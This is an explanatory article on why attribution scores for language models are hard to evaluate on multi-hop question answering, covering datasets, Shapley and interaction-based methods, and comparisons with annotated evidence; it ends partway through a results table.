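# Why attribution scores are hard to evaluate on multi-hop question answering

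## Attribution scores and multi-hop questions

An attribution score measures how much one part of a language model's input, such as a word, sentence or passage, contributed to its output. If a user gives a model ten encyclopedia passages and a question, attribution scores rank the passages by how much each contributed to the answer. People use these scores to attach citations to generated statements, find passages a model misread, and catch text that an attacker has planted in the input. Checking whether the scores are right is difficult in general, and especially so for multi-hop questions, whose writers intended the reader to combine facts from two or more passages.

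To compute attribution scores, one first splits the text given to the model into d parts. An attribution method then takes the model, the question, the parts and the response, and returns a real number for each part. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things this number could mean. A contributive score tracks what caused the model to produce a statement, while a corroborative score tracks what supports the statement. The two differ when a model misreads a passage, because the passage caused the false answer but nothing in the input supports that answer. The main methods are all designed to produce contributive scores.

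### Ways of computing a score

Removal, the most direct method, deletes one part of the text, runs the model again, and scores that part by how far the probability of the original response falls. This takes one extra run per part. Some researchers leave the gap empty, while *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes methods that fill it with end-of-sequence markers or, to keep the text natural, words that a second model predicts.

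Gradient methods replace the reruns with calculus. A model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, and one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to each of them. Input-times-gradient, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, multiplies each number by its slope. A slope is only accurate close to the point where one takes it, so integrated gradients averages the slopes at m points on the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

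score = (x − x′) · (1/m) Σᵢ ∂ℓ/∂x, with the slope at step i taken at x′ + (i/m)(x − x′)

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the answer. Even the averaged version is an approximation, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka attribution* that gradients can be unreliable predictors of the effect of a real intervention on the network.

Attention methods use weights that the model computes anyway. When a transformer produces a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight. The simplest method scores each part of the context by adding up its weights across all heads and layers. However, some heads are much more useful for this than others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) looked at one answer about field goals in a football report. One head concentrated on the three distances the answer mentioned, while two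 others concentrated on seemingly unrelated text. The paper's method therefore uses removal experiments to learn a separate coefficient for each head.

Relevance propagation treats the answer's score as a fixed amount of credit and passes it back from the output, layer by layer, until all of it is assigned to the input tokens.

The last family fits a simple surrogate model to many removals at once. Draw a random list v of ones and zeros, one entry per part, keep the parts marked 1, and record the probability f(v) of the original response. After enough draws, fit a linear formula

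f̂(v) = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

and read each weight wᵢ as the score of part i. The method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, ContextCite, fits the log-odds of the response, because a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, and adds a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In their example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals sufficed for a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences carried most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. That is the favourable case for a linear formula, which has no term for two parts acting together.

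Practical limits often determine which family of attribution methods people use. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that companies selling access to a model through an API usually withhold its gradients and attention weights. That leaves removal and surrogate methods, which require a lot of computation when the input has many parts.

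### Multi-hop questions

A hop is one step of reasoning that draws evidence from one document. Under the definition in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), the number of hops in a question is the number of distinct documents needed to answer it. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" One passage identifies the singer as Thom Yorke, and another gives his date of birth. This is a bridge question, and Yorke is the bridge entity, the person or thing that one passage identifies and the next describes. A comparison question instead compares two things, as in "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" Answering it requires the passages on both bands.

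Supporting passages state a fact needed to answer the question, and the other passages in the input are distractors, usually on a similar topic. A supporting passage can look like a distractor until one has read the other supporting passage it connects to. *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) gives an example from HotpotQA in which the second passage seems useless alone but becomes useful given the first.

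Distractors can also affect a model's answers. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a model all the supporting passages for two-hop questions and then added a single distractor. Answer quality fell by more than 26%. For three- and four-hop questions, it fell by about 14%. A distractor can therefore deserve a nonzero score even though no fact in it is needed.

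### Four datasets and the evidence they mark

Most experiments on attribution and multi-hop questions use a few public datasets. Each dataset comes with gold evidence, the sentences or passages marked as needed for the answer. How useful that evidence is depends on how the dataset was built.

For HotpotQA's bridge questions, Yang and colleagues paired the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article with a paragraph from an article it links to, because the subject of the linked article can often serve as a bridge entity. They showed crowd workers these pairs and asked for a question that needed both paragraphs. For comparison questions, they drew two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things. Workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer to each question they wrote. Each question comes with its two supporting passages and eight distractors, in random order. A search program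 picked the distractors from Wikipedia for their overlap with the question's wording. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) reports that about 80% of the questions are bridge questions.

The marked sentences are one person's judgement. At least three other workers redid each of 1,000 questions. Even when compared with the closest of their responses, the original worker's answer and set of sentences both matched exactly only 52.3% of the time. Workers agreed less about the sentences than about the answers.

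Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, used templates instead of workers to write the questions. Their dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, pairs Wikipedia summaries with Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, property and object. A bridge question combines two triples that share an entity, called the bridge. For example, (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment) and (Summit Entertainment, founded by, Bernd Eichinger) produce a question about the founder of the company that distributed the film. The program kept such a question only if the first passage named the bridge but not the answer, and the second contained the answer. Some questions make the bridge less explicit by using a logical rule to merge two relations into one, such as replacing "mother's father" with "maternal grandfather".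 Others compare two things that each need a bridge, such as the birth dates of two films' directors, and have four supporting passages. The dataset labels both the supporting sentences and the triples that connect each question to its answer.

Models can sometimes skip a hop and still answer correctly. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) designed the *MuSiQue* dataset to make that harder. They took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined two whenever the answer to one was a named entity in the other. They then blanked out that entity in the second question and discarded the question if trained models could still answer it, which left only 26.5% of the second questions. A similar filter removed first questions that models could answer without any text. They linked the remaining pairs into chains of up to four hops. For example, the steps in answering "What currency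 is used where Billy Giles dies?" are Belfast, Northern Ireland and the pound sterling. MuSiQue labels supporting paragraphs, but not individual sentences, and includes the sub-questions and their answers. A companion version pairs each question with a similar one that the passages cannot answer.

*MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) takes two-hop questions from the other three datasets and adds a step whose result no passage states. For example, it changes a question about the date of birth of Louis XIV's father to one about the date three weeks later. The dataset supplies the two supporting passages and no distractors, so it is less useful for testing whether scores separate supporting passages from distractors.

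| Dataset | Built by | Questions | Passages per question | Evidence it marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Yang and colleagues | 112,779 | 10, of which 2 supporting | sentences |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Ho and colleagues | 192,606 | 10, of which 2 or 4 supporting | sentences and fact triples |
| MuSiQue | Trivedi and colleagues | 24,814 answerable | 20, of which 2 to 4 supporting | paragraphs, sub-questions and their answers |
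| MoreHopQA | Schnitzler and colleagues | 1,118 checked by people | 2, both supporting | paragraphs, sub-questions and their answers |

Gold evidence can also be wrong. While looking for usable questions in MuSiQue, Schnitzler and colleagues found one about the spouse of the person who wrote *Queen of the Elephants*. One gold paragraph names the writer, Mark Shand. The other describes the actress Clio Goldsmith, the expected answer, but never mentions Shand, so a correct answer must rely on prior knowledge of the marriage or a guess.

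### Faithful and plausible

An attribution score is a claim about a model, but even flawless gold evidence would describe only the question. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations that most later work uses. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Attribution scores are therefore faithful if they match what influenced the output and plausible if they match what a person would consider relevant.

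Plausible scores can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when they saw content words highlighted, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Gold labels are also unsuitable because they reflect what people think the model *should* do, and an explanation has to be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong.

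No dataset can record the reasoning each model actually uses, because annotators write their annotations once and many different models then answer the questions. One model may combine the two passages while another uses an answer memorized in training, and a single annotation cannot accurately describe both. Researchers can save every number a particular network computes while answering, but none of those numbers is labelled "contribution of passage B", and the attribution method is meant to work out that contribution.

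Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. In their work on attention, Cohen-Wang and colleagues count tokens as influencing a response if deleting them would substantially change it. This makes influence measurable, but it builds one particular test into the definition. Tests based on other assumptions can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

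Explanations that give each part of the input its own score rely on the assumption that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions they found in the literature, without endorsing it. A question designed to require two passages together violates it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since a method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

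### A running example

With real questions there is always the chance that the model learned the answer in training. In that case, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues noted when they introduced ContextCite, correct scores would point to no passage at all. Invented names remove the problem. Suppose the input holds ten passages, as in HotpotQA:

- Passage A: Ilse Brandt composed the opera *Velmara*.
- Passage B: Ilse Brandt was born in Torne.
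- Eight distractors about other operas, composers and towns.

The question is where the composer of *Velmara* was born, and Brandt is the bridge entity. In this hypothetical example, the model gives "Torne" a probability of 0.9 when the input contains both passages A and B, and 0.1 when either or both are missing. The distractors make no difference. A real model with only passage B might well answer "Torne" anyway, because the passage names a composer's birthplace.

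Let a be 1 if passage A is present and 0 if it is not, and define b in the same way for passage B. The model's whole behaviour on the question is then

f(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.8ab

Adding passage A raises the probability by 0.8 when passage B is present and does not change it when B is absent. The same is true with A and B swapped.

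## How scores divide credit between passages needed together

In the running example, passages A and B raise the probability of "Torne" by 0.8, but only when both are present. An attribution method has to divide that gain between them, and the standard methods do this differently.

Cooperative game theory provides a common notation. The passages are the players, and v(S) is the value that a group S of them produces together. Here, that value is the probability of the original answer when the input contains only the passages in S. Without the distractors, v(none), v(A) and v(B) are all 0.1, and v(AB) is 0.9.

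*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) measures v by generating the answer once from all the documents, then feeding the same answer tokens back with each smaller set of documents.

### Leave-one-out, Shapley and interaction terms

A passage's leave-one-out score is v(all passages) minus v(all passages except that one). For passage A this is v(AB) − v(B) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and passage B also gets 0.8. The scores add up to 1.6, twice the gain from having both passages, because removing either one loses the same 0.8 and both scores count it.

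Shapley values avoid the double counting by averaging each passage's credit over every order in which the passages could be added. In a given order, a passage's credit is the change in v when it is added. Whichever of A and B is added first gets 0, and the other gets 0.8, so each averages 0.4. A distractor gets 0 in every order.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, list four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination:

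- The scores add up to the total gain.
- Two passages with the same effect in every group get the same score.
- A passage that never changes v gets zero.
- If v is the sum of two games, each passage's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

Leave-one-out scores have all of these properties except the first. They take much less computation, though, because exact Shapley values require computing v for every possible group of passages, which means 1,024 groups for ten passages and over a million for twenty.

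Neither Shapley values nor leave-one-out scores show that the model needs both passages. Suppose a different model gains 0.4 from each passage, whether or not the other is present. Its Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.4, the same as the original model's, but deleting passage A lowers its probability to 0.5 and the original model's to 0.1. A leave-one-out score of 0.8 for passage A is also ambiguous, because a model that needs only passage A would have the same score.

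The pairwise interaction term measures what is missing:

I(A, B) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

In the running example, the interaction between the two passages is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, which is the entire gain. The interaction is zero if the passages' separate effects add up, and negative if the passages repeat the same fact. The four hypothetical models in the table all have v(none) = 0.1 and v(AB) = 0.9. The last model can often guess "Torne" from passage B alone, because B names a composer's birthplace.

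| Behaviour of the model | v(A) | v(B) | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both passages | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Gains 0.4 from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0 |
| Needs only A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0 | 0 |
| Often guesses from B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.3 |

With two relevant passages, the interaction term equals the sum of the leave-one-out scores minus the total gain (1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 in the first row). With three or more, this difference combines the effects of several pairs and of larger groups, so it can't be used to recover the individual interaction terms.

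Interaction also depends on the scale of v. Suppose each passage triples the probability, from 0.1 to 0.3 with one passage and to 0.9 with both. The interaction term is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 on the probability scale, but zero on the log-probability scale, where each tripling adds the same amount. This matters because some methods use probabilities and others use log-probabilities or log-odds. The running example has an interaction on all of these scales, because one passage alone has no effect.

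Two methods can therefore give different scores for the same model and both be correct by their own definitions, so disagreement between them is weak evidence that either is wrong. Which one to use depends on the purpose. A search company dividing a payment among publishers needs scores that add up to the total, while an engineer deciding whether to drop one passage needs leave-one-out scores.

A text chunk's retrieval score can be a poor guide to how much the answer depends on that chunk. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) compares the scores a system used to retrieve chunks with the effect of removing each chunk, over 7,384 HotpotQA questions. The correlation between a chunk's score and the change in exact-match accuracy was only 0.072. When the system had retrieved both supporting chunks, the answer depended more on the higher-scoring one in 47.3% of cases, no better than chance.

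### Evidence of joint need in real questions

Real questions could in principle behave like the second row of the table. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) used an entailment model to estimate the probability that two passages together support a statement containing the correct answer to a HotpotQA question. The probability averaged 0.025 for two distractors, 0.127 for a gold passage with a distractor, and 0.540 for the two gold passages.

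With two distractors standing in for "none", the interaction formula gives 0.540 − 0.127 − 0.127 + 0.025 = 0.311, about 60% of the total gain of 0.515. Length does not explain this interaction, because the gold pairs were the shortest texts. The result suggests that the questions mostly require both passages. However, an entailment model judges support and does not answer the question, so a model answering the questions might still need only one passage.

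In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) placed the two gold documents for each MuSiQue question at various positions among 18 documents. Ministral-8B-Instruct answered 29.71% of questions correctly with both gold documents in the first third of the input and 18.67% with both in the middle third. With one in each, accuracy was 21.54%, below the 24.19% average of the other two figures. The paper calls this the weakest link effect because the less visible document limits the whole answer. The result is consistent with the model needing both documents, but a shortfall of under three percentage points doesn't show how often it does.

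### SPEX: finding groups of sentences that matter together

Computing every interaction term directly is feasible only for short inputs. Twenty sentences have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) introduced a method for finding the important groups without checking them all.

SPEX starts from a Fourier transform, which rewrites v as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of input parts. The term for a group T has a fixed size F(T), and its sign flips once for every member of T that is present in the input:

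v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^(number of members of T in S)

In the running example, F(none) = 0.3, F(A) = F(B) = −0.2 and F(AB) = 0.2. With both passages present, the sum is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. With only passage A, it is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1. The interaction term is 4 × F(AB) = 0.8. Ten passages have 1,024 possible groups, and only four have nonzero terms in this example. SPEX relies on real models also having few large terms, a property called sparsity.

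The method then has three steps.

1. **Choose the masks and run the model.** A mask is a pattern of parts to blank out. SPEX chooses patterns that sort the unknown terms into bins, so that the measurements give the sum of the terms in each bin. If large terms are rare, many bins contain only one. SPEX then repeats the measurements with shifted masks, and each shift flips the sign of a term or leaves it alone, depending on which parts belong to its group. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering messages from noisy signals, so a decoder can work out the group from the sequence of signs even if small terms in the same bin add noise.
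2. **Build the surrogate function.** Each time the decoder identifies a term, SPEX subtracts it from the other bins that contain it. This may leave another large term alone in its bin, ready for decoding. The process repeats until it finds nothing new, and the terms found so far form a surrogate that predicts the model's output for any mask.
3. **Read off the scores.** Simple formulas convert the terms into Shapley values, interaction terms and other scores.

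Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 100 HotpotQA examples, using a version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct compressed to 8-bit numbers. Each sentence was one input part, and they masked a sentence by replacing it with a placeholder for unknown text. They based v on the log-probability of the model's original answer. They ran the model 21,504 times for a question with 12 to 36 sentences and 31,488 times for one with 93 to 215.

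The main test used R² to measure how well each method's surrogate predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per example. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for worse predictions. Three of the comparison methods score only single sentences. LIME fits a linear formula that gives more weight to masks with few removals, and SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of masks. The Banzhaf value is the average change in v from adding a sentence, over all combinations of the other sentences. A fourth method, Faith-Banzhaf, fits a term for every group up to a chosen size, so it becomes impractical as inputs grow. The table gives Faith-Banzhaf's best result at each length.

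| Sentences in input | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 |
| 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | not feasible |

SPEX beat the single-sentence methods at every input length, but its lead over the best of them fell from 0.49 on the shortest inputs to 0.10 on the longest. Faith-Banzhaf did slightly better than SPEX in the two middle groups. SPEX's main advantage over other interaction methods is therefore that it still runs on long inputs.

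In the running example, if every combination of passages is equally likely, the best linear formula is −0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b. It predicts 0.7 when both passages are present and 0.3 when only one is, and its R² is 2/3. If the model needed three passages instead of two, the best linear R² would be 3/7, or about 0.43. LIME and Banzhaf values scored between 0.38 and 0.53, roughly what one would expect if the answers depended on two or three sentences jointly. But the actual behaviour was more complicated, since SPEX's surrogates contained 73 to 108 terms on average, and a surrogate for a model that simply needed three sentences would have eight.

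Even exact Shapley values can score below zero on this test, so SHAP's negative results are less damning than they look. If a model needs three passages and gains 0.8 from having all of them, each passage's Shapley value is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. A linear formula that starts from v(none) and adds these values predicts large gains from one or two passages, when the actual gain is zero, and its R² is about −0.9. Kang and colleagues make the more general point that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output on the full input, not to predict the output on random masks.

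The removal test used each surrogate to choose the r sentences whose deletion should change the output most, then deleted them and measured the change. SPEX did better than every other method on HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, and better than the single-sentence methods on longer ones. This comparison is fairer for deciding which sentences to cut, because it tests the chosen sentences directly.

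Kang and colleagues also compared the ten strongest groups found by each interaction method with the sentences HotpotQA's annotators had marked. SPEX had the highest recovery rate at every number of training masks. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest group of three was exactly the three marked sentences. But the recovery rate is the average share of each group's members that annotators marked, so a group of one marked sentence scores 100%. A method could therefore score well by listing the two needed sentences separately, without detecting that they work together.

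### ProxySPEX: fewer runs of the model

Tens of thousands of runs per question is too many for most uses. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number by using a second regularity, which is that when a group has a large Fourier term, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from an important group were also important.

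ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and they learn this kind of nested structure well. ProxySPEX then uses an exact formula to extract the Fourier terms from the trees and keeps only the largest. About 200 terms were enough in the sentiment and captioning tasks, where ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs.

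The HotpotQA experiment used 50 examples with 64 to 128 sentences. For n sentences, it used up to 8n·log₂(n) masks, or about 5,300 for 100 sentences. The model is listed as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the main text but as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in the appendix. ProxySPEX predicted outputs better than a linear formula, and its lead grew as the number of masks increased. With this smaller number of masks, SPEX did not find more influential sentences than the linear formula did.

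Trees did badly in simulations where large groups mattered but their subgroups did not. When a model needs passages together, the subgroups matter too. In the running example, the terms for A, B and the pair all have the same size, 0.2, and the same pattern holds for a model that needs three or four passages. A tree can therefore split on passage A first and then capture how its effect depends on passage B. This makes ProxySPEX's assumption a good fit for multi-hop questions, at least where the model combines the passages.

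### MaxShapley: scoring each source alone

Patel and colleagues wanted Shapley values cheap enough for a search engine that pays its sources. Their method, MaxShapley, never reruns the answering model. A second language model splits the answer into key points and gives every source i a score sᵢⱼ from 0 to 1 for how well it supports key point j. A group of sources I is then worth

U(I) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max sᵢⱼ, taking the maximum over the sources in I

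where wⱼ is the weight of key point j. Each key point counts only its best supporting source, and the results are added up.

The maximum makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. Suppose passage A scores 0.3 and passage B scores 0.7 on one key point. Both passages cover the first 0.3, so they split that credit and get 0.15 each. Only passage B covers the remaining 0.4, so its total credit is 0.55. For m passages, this takes one sort and one pass through the list.

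Can this utility represent two passages that support a point only jointly? It cannot. For a single key point the interaction term is

max(s_A, s_B) − s_A − s_B = −min(s_A, s_B)

which is never positive. Adding up key points with positive weights does not help. In the running example each passage should be worth nothing alone and 0.8 with the other, but the maximum of zero and zero is zero.

Patel and colleagues suggest an extension that adds value when several sources support the same point. In their proposed formula, a second source adds at most as much as the first, so the interaction term is at most zero. A different rule could make one source worth nothing and two worth something, but it would also reward two copies of passage A.

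MaxShapley instead handles multi-hop questions by splitting the answer into key points, each of which a single source can support. One HotpotQA question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The key points are that Shirley Temple played Archer and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States. In the running example, the key points are "Ilse Brandt composed *Velmara*" and "Ilse Brandt was born in Torne". With equal weights and full support, passages A and B each get half the credit, as they do with ordinary Shapley values. This credit is right, but the utility treats the passages as separate contributions, so it would value passage A alone at half the total.

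This depends on the answer stating each step of the chain. The prompt for extracting key points contains the question and the answer but not the sources. If the answer is just "Torne", nothing in the prompt mentions Ilse Brandt. The obvious key point would then be "the composer of *Velmara* was born in Torne", which neither passage supports alone.

Kumar's experiments show that splitting the question well can make a large difference. With the original MuSiQue question, the entailment model ranked a random gold passage for a later hop above a random distractor with probability 0.546, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This rose to 0.840 with the dataset's own sub-questions, but only to 0.637 when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the sub-questions using the top retrieved paragraph.

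Scoring passages separately can identify the right ones for a multi-hop question, even though separate scores cannot show that the passages work only together. Jain and Garimella trained a small model that reads the question and a single passage. They trained it on scores from GPT-4o, which had seen a full chain of reasoning for each question. On HotpotQA, 88% of the passages the small model ranked in the top two were gold. Kumar's conclusion that filtering passages one at a time cannot work for multi-hop questions is therefore too strong.

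MaxShapley also identifies the relevant sources fairly well. Patel and colleagues relabelled 100 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue by hand, with six sources per question. For each question, they compared the relevant sources with the same number of top-scoring sources, using the Jaccard index (the number of sources in both sets divided by the number in either). With GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley scored 0.88 on MuSiQue and used 5.4% of the tokens needed for exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP, the SHAP method from the SPEX comparison, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

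Leave-one-out scored 0.52 on HotpotQA when it removed whole sources and 0.26 when it removed sentences. If two of the six sources are relevant, picking two at random gives about 0.24 on average, so the sentence version was hardly better than guessing. However, these scores don't cleanly measure the quality of leave-one-out, because v was a language model's grade for a newly written answer, and the grades were erratic. For example, two answers with the same meaning, that Connie May Fowler was a memoirist, received 0.3 and 1.0. The same noise affects the exact Shapley values that Patel and colleagues used as a reference, and MaxShapley agreed with the human labels on HotpotQA better than those values did.

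The relabelled MuSiQue questions were mostly two-hop. On the full development set of 2,417 questions, MaxShapley's average Jaccard index was lower but still above 0.70, and it fell as the number of hops rose. Patel and colleagues did not isolate the cause. One possible cause is the way the answer is split. In a test on 30 MuSiQue questions, skipping the step that filters out redundant key points raised the index from 0.76 to 0.89, while the same change on HotpotQA lowered it from 0.83 to 0.81.

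## Comparing scores with the passages people marked

The most common test of attribution scores compares them with gold evidence, the parts of the input that annotators marked. A researcher ranks the input's sentences, passages or tokens by score and checks whether the marked ones rank highest.

A cut-off turns the ranking into a selection. Precision is the share of the selected parts that annotators marked, recall is the share of the marked parts that the selection contains, and F1 combines the two:

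F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Other measures don't require choosing a single cut-off. One is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off is lowered. Researchers usually estimate this area with average precision, the mean of the precision values at each rank where a marked part appears. Another is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random marked part ranks above a random unmarked one.

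AUROC can be high even when the ranking is poor. If annotators marked two of 40 sentences and a method ranks them fifth and sixth, AUROC is 0.89 but average precision is 0.27.

### Choosing a cut-off

In the running example, suppose method X ranks passage B first, then three distractors, then passage A, while method Y ranks a distractor first, then A, then B.

| Measure | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
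| F1, top one | 0.67 | 0 |
| F1, top two | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1, top three | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average precision | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Which method scores higher depends on the measure, and even the two measures without a cut-off rank the methods differently. A cut-off of 10% doesn't resolve this. It selects only one of ten passages when the question needs two, but it selects five of 50 sentences, which is usually more than annotators marked.

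How real systems compare can also depend on how many predictions are counted. In *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension* (2024), retrieval systems did well when only the top prediction counted, but a system that split answers into parts did better when more predictions counted.

On multi-hop questions, a method can get full marks for top-one accuracy without finding the second passage. Hits@k, one of the retrieval measures in *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), has a similar problem because it requires only one piece of gold evidence among the top k. Recall is stricter because, as *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) points out, a method that names a single span of text cannot reach full recall when there are several gold spans.

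*DeltaTrace* (2026) selects the top-ranked HotpotQA sentences until they fill 30% of the text, and gives credit only if they include every marked sentence. If all passages were the same length, method Y would pass and method X would fail. *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (2026) instead checks whether the selection includes at least one marked sentence from each of the two gold paragraphs. This better measures whether a method found both hops, since it doesn't penalize a method for missing a second marked sentence in the same paragraph.

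### Results on HotpotQA and MuSiQue

In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) reported several of these measures side by side. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has to learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. Their method, CAMAB, treats each sentence as a machine. It keeps an uncertain estimate of each sentence's weight in a linear formula, draws one plausible set of weights, and runs the model on the sentences whose drawn weight is positive, then updates the estimates and repeats. The runs therefore concentrate on sentences that look important, while SHAP spreads its runs without regard to earlier results.

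The test used 200 HotpotQA questions with at most 40 sentences each, Llama-3.1-8B, and 40 runs per question. CAMAB ranked a marked sentence first for 78% of questions, compared with 68% for SHAP and 5.5% for random scores. Its average precision was 0.688 and SHAP's was 0.598. For the top two sentences, CAMAB's F1 was 0.607. If every question had exactly two marked sentences, CAMAB's second-ranked sentence would be correct only about 43% of the time. Some questions have more, so the true figure may be higher, but a second marked sentence was clearly harder to find than the first.

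Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, used only top-one accuracy. Their leave-one-out method measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change at each position in the response. On MuSiQue, where inputs averaged 94 sentences, they report that it improved on earlier methods by an average of about 10.7% across four models.

One of their examples shows how little top-one accuracy can reveal about the first hop. The question asks for the date of birth of the person who was part of Ratata, a Swedish pop group. The sentence giving Mauro Scocco's date of birth scored 18.64, and the sentence naming him as the group's singer scored 0.11. Top-one accuracy counts this as a success. The low score may still be correct, because another sentence in the input also connects Scocco with Ratata, and the model could still read it when the sentence naming him as singer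 was removed. In a HotpotQA example about the home city of a grocery company, the response stated both steps, and the passages supporting them scored 6.73 and 6.14.

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, reported their results separately by number of hops. They looked for the parts of a network that carry an answer from the text to the output. They copied the activity of one component at a time from a run on corrupted text into a run on clean text, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. One of the attention heads they identified focused sharply on the answer's location in the text. For each token of the answer, their method, AttnAttrib, selects the sentence where this head's attention peaks.

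On HotpotQA, the average F1 for Llama-3-8B was 0.59 for one hop, 0.51 for two, 0.53 for three, 0.50 for four and 0.43 for five. For Vicuna, another open model, it fell from 0.57 to 0.36 over the same range. Basu and colleagues warn that the number of examples varies between groups, especially beyond two hops, but they don't give the counts. They also don't define "hop". It can't mean the number of supporting passages, because HotpotQA questions have only two. If it means the number of marked sentences, part of the decline could come from how F1 is calculated. A method that returns two correct sentences when annotators marked five has an F1 of at most 0.57.

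The drop from one hop to two is the better-supported part of the result, and the method's design may explain it. In the running example, a head that attends to the answer would attend to "Torne" in passage B, but there is no obvious reason it would attend to passage A. Basu and colleagues recommend using multi-hop questions to find the heads, instead of the single-fact questions they used.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limit in its formula, which gives an input token a positive score for an answer token only if the two are identical. So no word in passage A could get a positive score for the answer "Torne".

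Longer inputs also make marked sentences harder to find. *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* trained a 4-billion-parameter model to highlight evidence for a larger one, and tested it on 300 HotpotQA questions with a limit of four highlighted sentences per question. Recall fell from 0.755 to 0.689 as paragraphs from other questions lengthened the input from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

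### Models trained to name supporting sentences

Another approach trains a model to name the supporting sentences directly. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*. To create the training data, they took sentences from linked Wikipedia articles, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a question and answer that those sentences supported, and then added as many as three similar articles as distractors. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to find the original sentences, given the question, the answer and the full text. The table gives results on HotpotQA in percent.

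| Model | Training for the task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | none | 5.3 | 28.1 | 8.9 |
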